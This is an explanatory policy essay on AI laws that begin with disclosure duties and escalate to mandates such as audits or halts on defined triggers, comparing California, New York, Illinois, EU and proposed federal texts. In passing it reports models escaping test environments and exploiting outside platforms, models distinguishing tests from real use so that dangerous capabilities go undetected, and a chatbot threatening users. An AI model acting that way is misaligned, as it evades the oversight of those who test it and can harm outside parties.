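# AI laws that begin with disclosure and escalate to binding mandates on defined triggers

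## What an escalating design is, and which laws and bills contain one

An escalating design is a law that starts by requiring AI developers to publish and report information, and that sets in advance the conditions under which stricter duties apply. These stricter duties are mandates, such as an outside audit, a minimum safeguard, a licence or a halt, and the condition that brings a mandate into force is its trigger. The American states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI systems, and all three begin with disclosure. During the second half of 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and advocacy groups proposed federal laws that would go further. A few of these texts contain triggers that take effect automatically, but more often they authorize an official to act.

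All of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so drafters instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers models above 10²⁶ operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause would take about 116 days to reach that number. A coverage threshold is a figure like this, whether for compute, revenue or spending, above which a developer falls under the law or one of its tiers.

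The usual first duty is to publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at given levels of capability. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, distinguishes between outside audits of compliance (whether the developer follows its framework) and of adequacy (whether the framework meets the minimum standards). A developer can pass a compliance audit every year by following a weak framework.

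Some proposals give part of this work to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices. California already has a statute on IVOs, Senate Bill 813 (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). ARI sees no healthy market for IVOs today and wants government to do the assessments until one exists. The federal government's testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into statute and had the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director.

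Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It matters for an escalating design because a federal act could remove state duties at once, while its own stricter duties would depend on a trigger that might never be met.

### The skeleton of a trigger

Under a complete escalation clause, if body D finds condition C on evidence E, duty M applies from date T until exit condition X.

In an invented example, a legislature worries that AI models will help people make dangerous viruses, so it passes a rule for developers. The rule applies if an accredited laboratory (D) reports that a model enables volunteers without biological training to complete a listed laboratory procedure (C) in a trial that follows a published protocol (E). The developer must then keep the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) at a stated level of security and submit to a yearly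 audit (M). These duties start 60 days after the laboratory files its report (T). They end when a second laboratory repeats the trial with the developer's safeguards switched on and finds that the volunteers do no better than people working without the model (X).

Drafters can leave any of these slots empty, and each gap causes a different problem. If the statute names no D, the developer and its critics can argue for years over whether C has occurred. If it names no E, the deciding body can demand ever more proof or accept almost none. If it leaves T open, someone can claim that the duty must wait for further rules. If it has no X, only the legislature can lift the duty once the danger has passed, so the developer has a reason to seek repeal of the whole clause.

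The invented rule is self-executing, since nobody in government has to decide to act. If the legislature replaced "the developer must" with "the Secretary may require the developer to", the trigger would be discretionary. A statute that kept "must" but made the duty depend on the Secretary finding that the model poses a severe risk would have the same effect less visibly, because the Secretary could avoid acting by making no finding. Even the laboratory version has a similar weakness, because somebody has to commission the trial. The legislature would need to require a trial before every release.

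### Five designs that resemble it

A law that only requires disclosure does not escalate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and those duties stay the same however many alarming reports come in. The state has begun to move toward stricter rules without a trigger. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 and convened experts after what Random Lengths News describes as dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. On 18 November he released the experts' recommendations: baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs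 its own successor without human input. California may well end up with strict mandates this way, but the governor and then the legislature will have had to agree to them after the incidents happened. An escalating design tries to secure that agreement beforehand.

Some bills require a recommendation by a deadline but leave Congress to decide whether to impose binding duties. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems, and Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists licensing, certification and a new agency among the measures that the recommendation could include.

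Other bills impose their mandates from the first day. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, even if no alarming discovery had been made. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The bill does contain an automatic step, which allows the developer to deploy if the government misses its deadline.

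A fixed tier for large firms is hard to tell apart from an escalating design because both can use the same thresholds. The tier puts heavier duties on firms because of their size. If the same five companies are in it at enactment and five years later, nothing has escalated, even if their models have become more capable. But when a company grows past the threshold, new duties apply automatically. The tier is therefore a self-executing trigger for that company, but it measures size and tracks danger only as far as danger grows with size.

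A general power to intervene lets an official decide when to restrict a model. ARI asserts that the Trump administration already works this way, "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A statute can limit such a power by specifying the condition for an order, the evidence required and how long the order lasts. The power then has most of the parts of an escalating design, but still lacks anything that compels its use.

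### Where the idea came from

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2024) gave the underlying idea its usual name, the if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a given capability, the developer must have given risk mitigations in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. One of his examples was a model able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Companies had begun to publish policies of this kind in 2023. In the terms of the skeleton, an if-then commitment supplies C and M. A company that makes one voluntarily also tends to act as D, since it runs the tests and interprets the results.

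*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, called on governments to adopt policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed. This would put the commitment in law instead of leaving it to companies. The article left open which milestones should count and who would declare that a model had reached one, and legislators have struggled with both questions since.

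The British government had taken a more guarded position in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its AI white paper. It would consider binding measures for the most capable systems if it determined that existing mitigations were no longer adequate and that it had identified a targeted intervention. Before legislating, it also wanted to be satisfied that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk and that voluntary measures would not work across all the relevant companies. The response resembles an escalating design because it states conditions for legislating in advance. But ministers would judge whether each condition was met, with no test, outside body or date attached, so a later government could always say that the conditions had not been met.

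Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has turned this idea into two different legislative proposals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November 2026 that includes mandatory safety thresholds for companies to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This would make an if-then commitment a legal duty. The draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with members of Congress was much more cautious. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Department of Commerce could move to halt a model under that draft, and only by asking a federal judge.

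### The instruments at the start of December 2026

The enacted state laws take effect over three years. According to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam for the law firm Baker McKenzie, California's act takes effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. The federal texts are all still proposals.

| Instrument | Status | First-stage duties | Trigger | What follows | Self-executing or discretionary |
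|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | None | No further stage | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; effective January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | None tied to growing danger | No further stage | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Safety frameworks | The year 2028 | Annual independent compliance audit | Self-executing |
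| EU AI Act | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Technical documentation, published summary of training data | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Self-executing on compute, though the provider may contest it; discretionary on designation |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), size tiers | In committee since 23 July 2026 | Transparency reports, incident reports | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework and annual audit; at the top tier, an IVO | Self-executing |
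| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | As above | As above | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction of a model | Discretionary |
| Trahan's revision | Summary of 19 November 2026; bill text to follow | Wider incident reporting, disclosure on recursive self-improvement | Press accounts mention no new one | Audits on recursive self-improvement | Open until the text appears |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of 19 November 2026; bill text to follow | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency | Serious and immediate danger from a model | Emergency authority to stop the model | Discretionary, as its sponsors describe it |
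| ARI blueprint | Advocacy proposal, August 2026 | Frameworks that meet federal standards, government examination, quarterly filings | Stop conditions in the developer's framework; present or imminent severe harm | Halt by the developer; emergency order | Partly self-executing for the first; discretionary for the second |

Illinois has the simplest self-executing step. Audits begin in 2028 whether or not AI has become more dangerous by then, and no official can start them earlier in response to greater danger. The European Union's law comes closer to tracking the technology. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and the extra duties apply unless the provider shows that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, but that requires a decision.

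The FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of trigger. Under the bill text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer's size is assessed on the first day of each month using figures from the preceding 36 months. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development; the corresponding figures for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. If the act has been law for more than a year and a developer first qualifies as large on 1 April, it must publish a safety framework and retain an auditor by 30 June, 90 days later, even if no official has noticed that it qualifies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would base obligations on what a system can do, but the bill's tiers depend on compute, revenue and spending.

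The danger of a particular model matters mainly in the emergency provisions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly a present or impending risk of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage. An IVO that reaches the same conclusion must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary is not required to respond.

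Even supporters of the bill have noticed the gap between the annual audit and the emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would push companies to close gaps in risk mitigation before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident involve no harm, while the government could act only on large events. A developer might therefore have to report losing control of a model, but the report alone would create no new duty.

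A developer's own framework could also contain a trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to identify risk thresholds, assess each model against them and review the results when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it internally. It would also have to comply with its framework, so a promise to withhold any model above a certain threshold would be legally binding, unlike a voluntary if-then commitment. However, the company would write the promise itself, and could materially change the framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days. How well such a trigger worked would depend on the minimum requirements for frameworks, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue.

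ARI would tighten that route. Under its blueprint, government would set minimum standards for frameworks and examine every covered developer from the outset, so the design is not disclosure-first. Frameworks would have to include the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If there was a dispute over whether a mitigation was adequate, work would halt until the parties resolved it. This is the closest any federal proposal in the table comes to a self-executing halt in response to danger, although the blueprint does not specify who may declare a dispute. Senior officials would also hold an emergency power, which they could use at their discretion.

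These texts do often end restrictions automatically. An emergency order under the ARI blueprint lapses after 72 hours unless the government petitions a court, and the whole regime lapses after nine years unless Congress renews it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. Drafters have mostly used clauses that take effect without a decision for ending restrictions, and for size tiers and calendar dates, where the facts are easy to establish.

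The two texts of 19 November leave more open. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a planned bill with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models, which suggests a power to act. Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are preparing the bill with the Republican Celeste Maloy. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, from the same day, would preserve state laws that are more protective. The July version would have barred new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

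### What the November elections changed

Before the elections of 3 November 2026, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing that month and told Saxena that the pieces of his AI package could be combined in time for a December floor vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees on 23 July. If the bill is not enacted before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

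*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance her revision without Obernolte, who had not yet signed on to the changes. She can consider this because Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, a Democratic majority will decide which bills receive hearings, and it has less need to trade preemption for Republican votes in the House.

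A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, if every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks getting the four senators is probably achievable. He expects an override to be hard at the present level of concern, given President Trump's opposition to binding AI regulation, unless the sponsors dilute the bill until it does little. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also says that bipartisan interest creates opportunities for legislation, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

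Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting to Congress and so-called kill switches are among the measures that might attract supermajorities. The first two belong to the disclosure stage of an escalating design, and a kill switch still needs a rule about when someone must use it. So Congress could pass the parts of a federal law that have the best prospects in 2027 without including any trigger to connect them.

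## The argument for fixing the escalation in advance

The case for an escalating design has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody yet knows how dangerous frontier models are or will become.
2. Disclosure duties will produce evidence about the danger.
3. Mandates are worth their cost only if the danger is likely enough.
4. Legislatures respond slowly once evidence arrives.
5. So a legislature should enact its response before the evidence exists, and make it conditional on that evidence.

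The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A conditional law addresses this dilemma by letting a legislature commit to a response without first concluding that the danger is real.

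### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mandate costs 10 a year and averts a loss of 100 a year if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is p, the mandate's expected net benefit is 100p − 10 a year, so it is worth imposing only if p is above 10%. At 5%, it loses 5 a year in expectation, and the legislature should not impose it. If disclosure then raises the probability to 40%, the mandate is worth 30 a year, and a legislature that took three years to act would forgo 90.

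Evidence does not have to be conclusive to raise the probability of danger from 5% to 40%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible worlds are dangerous, and disclosure produces an alarming report in 40 of those 50 and in 60 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 100 worlds with an alarm, 40 are dangerous, or 40%. In the 900 worlds without an alarm, the probability drops to about 1%. The mandate is still worth imposing after every alarm, even though most alarms come from safe worlds. But a trigger would not impose the mandate in the ten dangerous worlds that never produce an alarm.

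A poorly chosen trigger might also fire while the evidence still put the probability at 5%. The mandate would then lose 5 a year until someone lifted it, or 15 in total if only the legislature could do so and it again took three years. The slowness that justified acting early would prolong the mistake, so a clause like this needs an exit condition that works without new legislation. A trigger that fails to fire when the probability is 40% loses more, at 30 a year, and the loss may last longer than it would with no trigger, because legislators may think they have already dealt with the problem.

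The more a mandate costs, the more accurate its trigger has to be. With these numbers, a correct firing gains 30 a year and a wrong one loses 5, so the trigger is worthwhile if more than one firing in seven is correct. For a halt that costs 30 a year and averts the same loss, a correct firing gains only 10 and a wrong one loses 25, so more than five in seven have to be correct. It may therefore be reasonable to trigger an annual audit with a measure as crude as training compute, but a halt needs a much more precise trigger.

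These calculations also overstate the mandate's benefits by assuming it is fully effective. If it averted only half the loss, it would be worthwhile only above 20%. But they also assume the harm is a yearly loss that stops once the mandate begins. If the harm were a single irreversible catastrophe, delay could do far more damage.

### How well the premises hold

The danger is more uncertain in some areas than in others. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. There is less uncertainty about cyberattacks, since AI companies' own security analyses indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems are beginning to show abilities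 that raise concerns about cyber offence, biological misuse and autonomy, and that there are early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. A single probability for "AI danger" would hide the differences between these risks. A legislature could reasonably require safeguards against cyber misuse today and make safeguards against loss of control conditional on defined triggers.

The premise about disclosure has good support but one serious weakness. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that companies have reasons not to record dangers, because an engineer's worried email can cause them to lose a lawsuit. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the failure. The researchers propose 15 duties that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside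 risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They expect developers to take more care if courts and the public can inspect their documents.

The weakness of an escalating design is that developers have more to lose from an alarming test result. Under a pure disclosure law, the result embarrasses them. If it also brings a mandate into force, they have a reason to test less thoroughly or to describe the result more mildly. Testing is already getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If disclosure produced an alarm in only 10 of the 50 dangerous worlds instead of 40, the trigger would miss most of them. The first stage therefore has to specify the tests and let outsiders run some of them. A long period without harm doesn't prove much either. Casper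 and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in a 2024 article, which Casper and colleagues quote, that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policy. Until risks meet that standard, supporters of evidence-based policy favour testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also want to know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They see a use for if-then rules, which already exist in fiscal and disaster policy, because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

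Casper and colleagues reply that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all called for more research as a way to delay them. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those cost less and generate information.

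Both camps want disclosure now and differ mainly over how much proof a mandate needs. A trigger would force them to settle that in writing. If nobody has fixed how much evidence is enough, a company can ask for more indefinitely. However, Casper and colleagues would include more in the first stage than most drafters do. They count an outside risk assessment as process regulation and would allow governments to require it immediately, whereas Illinois waits until 2028 for its audits.

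Some developers fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules. One of Casper and colleagues' best replies is that heavier rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to adopt them. An escalating design gives up that reply, because a self-executing trigger imposes the heavier rules even if nobody is persuaded at the time. Developers therefore have more reason to fight the disclosure stage as well.

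Legislatures have a mixed record on speed. Governor Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, partly because he wanted policy based on empirical evidence, and signed Senate Bill 53 a year later. So a state can act quickly, at least when it asks only for disclosure. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July 2026. Legislators might move much faster after a disaster, but the loss would already have happened, and they would be drafting in a hurry.

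It is not obvious why legislatures that are slow to act on evidence would act without any. The best answer is that a conditional mandate is easier to vote for. A sceptic who puts the chance of an alarm at 1% expects the mandate in the example to cost 0.1 a year, and can accept that in exchange for something else. But the sceptic will also push for a trigger that can never be met. Fixing the escalation in advance therefore moves the political fight to the wording of the trigger, which fewer people follow.

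### Speed limits for a technology that nobody understands yet

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for limits that change with the evidence. In its model, one firm chooses how far to scale up a technology over time and cannot scale it back down. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. Society's payoff v rises with scale if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function, so the firm gives relatively more weight to gains, or less to losses, than society does. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.

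Scaling up the technology reveals what it does, but risks locking in harm. Waiting also reveals some side effects that take time to appear, but it postpones the benefits.

The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then uses that path as a cap. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty if it goes above. As the regulator learns more, the cap rises quickly, slowly or not at all.

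Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm may know or learn and however strong its appetite for risk. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, the regulator cannot improve on the path it has chosen. If the firm knows more and stays below the cap, society gains from its caution, because a firm that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when society would want it to. They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is the only such policy that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point at which it would do better to switch to another.

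The model supports making limits depend on evidence, but not necessarily making them law in advance. A time-consistent policy needs no commitment, because the model's regulator would choose to continue it at every stage. That regulator also acts without delay and never changes its aims. Early enactment is valuable because real legislatures are slow and their majorities can lose elections, which the model leaves out.

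Some of the other assumptions fit AI only in part. Irreversibility is realistic for an AI model whose weights anyone can download, but a company can withdraw one it runs on its own servers. The paper's model has no rival firms, although competition is a large part of why developers hurry. It also requires a cap that the regulator can measure and enforce. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to monitor them.

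They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. If they are right, a trigger that imposed such a pause would have delayed both the benefits and the evidence needed to decide when to end it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) raises a related difficulty. It treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, and that research uses the same compute as frontier AI development. A halt that left the chips idle could therefore slow safety research too.

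### Disclosure now and legislation later

The main alternative is to require disclosure first and write stricter law once the risks are clear. Anthropic and Amodei argued for this order before Amodei's November outline went further. Dean Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) is a draft federal statute that adopts a version of it. The draft would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months to publish frameworks, including their criteria for stopping training or deployment. It would also bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on how developers build and release models in four areas, including disclosure. The draft provides for no stricter federal duty after the bar lapses.

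Ball argues that prescriptive rules do not suit a technology at such an early stage, and that courts can adapt the ordinary duty of reasonable care better than a legislature can update fixed rules or licences. Later legislators would also know which dangers had materialized and could target them. Disclosure laws can also pass, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on publishing safety frameworks.

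Waiting has value if it produces a better law. Suppose waiting let legislators design a mandate that cost 6 a year instead of 10. At a 40% probability, it would be worth 34 a year instead of 30. But a single year's delay would lose 30, and the better design would need seven and a half years to make up for it. A legislature can also enact a trigger now and improve the mandate later. Liability helps less with the worst risks, because courts mostly act after the harm and no company could pay for mass casualties. Ball's approach is stronger if the decisive evidence takes a form that no drafter foresaw. An escalating law's mandate would then not take effect, and Congress would have to legislate anyway.

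### Mandates now

Others think the conditions for mandates have already been met, or that clear evidence will come too late. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that all three leading developers have weakened or found ways around their own safety promises over the past two years. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for audits by certified independent groups and for serious civil and criminal penalties.

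In the example, someone who puts the probability at 15% should impose the mandate today, since it is already worth 5 a year. Waiting for an alarm is also pointless if the first unmistakable sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself. This is the hardest objection for an escalating design to meet, and it succeeds for some duties. Audits and security requirements cost little relative to the harm they might prevent, so a fairly low probability justifies them.

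The argument is less convincing for expensive mandates. A halt that cost 30 a year would lose 15 a year at that same 15% probability, and people who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about whether the probability is 15% or 40%. Early mandates also risk fixing today's safety methods in law. ARI tries to avoid this by having a regulator revise the standards periodically, under a rule that revisions may relax technical requirements but may not reduce the public's margin of safety. The argument is still a good reason to put some mandates in the first stage and reserve triggers for the costlier ones.

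### Intervention case by case

A government can also skip general rules and step in when a particular model worries it. Other organizations partly support ARI's claim that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that an executive order in June 2026 expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models. But on 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the decision barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public altogether.

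Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. According to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The government did restrict releases under criteria that were not public, but it is harder to establish that it did so "regularly" from two episodes, one of which was a request that lasted 12 days.

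This approach is attractive because it is fast. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April and the controls came in June, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law. Officials can also use classified information, respond to dangers that no statute anticipated, and avoid publishing a threshold that developers could stay just below. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the arrangement, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

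But a fast response helps only if the government chooses to act. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know what would satisfy officials, a court has little basis for reviewing their decision, and the public cannot tell a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the controls. The same discretion would let officials clear a dangerous model made by a company they liked, and a later administration could stop intervening without repealing anything. An escalating law can keep an emergency power for dangers its drafters missed, as long as the dangers they did foresee have triggers that do not depend on that power.

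## Triggers based on compute, spending and revenue

The self-executing triggers that lawmakers have drafted for AI are mostly based on size. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, but can test what a model can do only once the model exists. According to *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute up front, so they can tell early that they will cross a threshold. Revenue and spending appear in accounts that companies already keep.

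Regulators can also check compute from outside. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track. Compute gave a rough forecast of capability too, because under the scaling laws a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly regular rate as compute and data grow. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, criticizes compute thresholds but still favors a bright line of some kind, because a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers unsure whether the law covered them.

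### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

| Tier | Condition | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
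| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

The duties accumulate under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, so a very large developer must meet all of them. A developer that spends $30 million a month reaches $1 billion in its 34th month, and one that spends $100 million a month reaches it in its tenth. If its revenue is also above $50 million, it moves up a tier. A developer in either of the two upper tiers can move down again when expensive months drop out of the 36-month window.

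A developer has to meet both dollar conditions. A laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, which requires no framework or audit. If it also kept its models for internal use, it would not have to publish release reports and would have few duties beyond reporting incidents. The bill counts the revenue of affiliates, which should bring in a laboratory that belongs to a large company. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, but a developer's lawyers could still rely on it.

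The sponsors intended the burden to vary with size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, the Republican co-sponsor, as saying that not every developer should face the same regulation. The June discussion draft used a simpler threshold, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), with IVO audits twice a year for developers above $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would have exceeded that threshold. Under the July bill, its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion keeps it out of the top tier regardless of its spending, so it needs a compliance audit but no IVO assessment of adequacy.

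The top tier's duty to retain an IVO also takes effect only if the Under Secretary licenses one with capacity for the work. A very large developer must retain an IVO within 90 days of qualifying or within a year of the first such licence, whichever is later. The bill sets a deadline of 180 days for the licensing rules but none for the first licence, and the Under Secretary can license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate.

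### The European presumption

The EU applies its threshold to individual models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, though its classification can be argued either way. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

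A provider seeking an exception must argue for it in the notification. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider bears the burden of proof, because the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated.

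The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria, and adds that a model's level of autonomy can be decisive. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies this way.

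If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations that could break into computer networks without supervision, the Commission could designate it, but nobody could do so under the FRONTIER Act. That bill also gives a developer above its threshold no way to show that its model is harmless. The European design misses fewer dangerous models and covers fewer harmless ones if the Commission uses its power well, but an unwilling Commission could fail to designate the dangerous model. Caputo also expects the numerical cutoff to determine which models are covered more often than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission's AI Office has too few staff and resources to examine every general-purpose model.

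New York's RAISE Act, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute to train. ARI's blueprint pairs compute with cost in a similar way. The cost condition keeps the law from covering ordinary models as compute gets cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million today and the price halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10²⁶ before the law applies. New York also covers models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) if the original meets both conditions. California's act does not mention distillation, although distillation can reproduce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute.

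### How a compute figure goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the legislature set its threshold there would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After two years, a developer could also use 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, to train a model that would originally have taken almost 9 × 10²⁶.

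A different rate changes the result a great deal:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same capability after two years | Time until it takes only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
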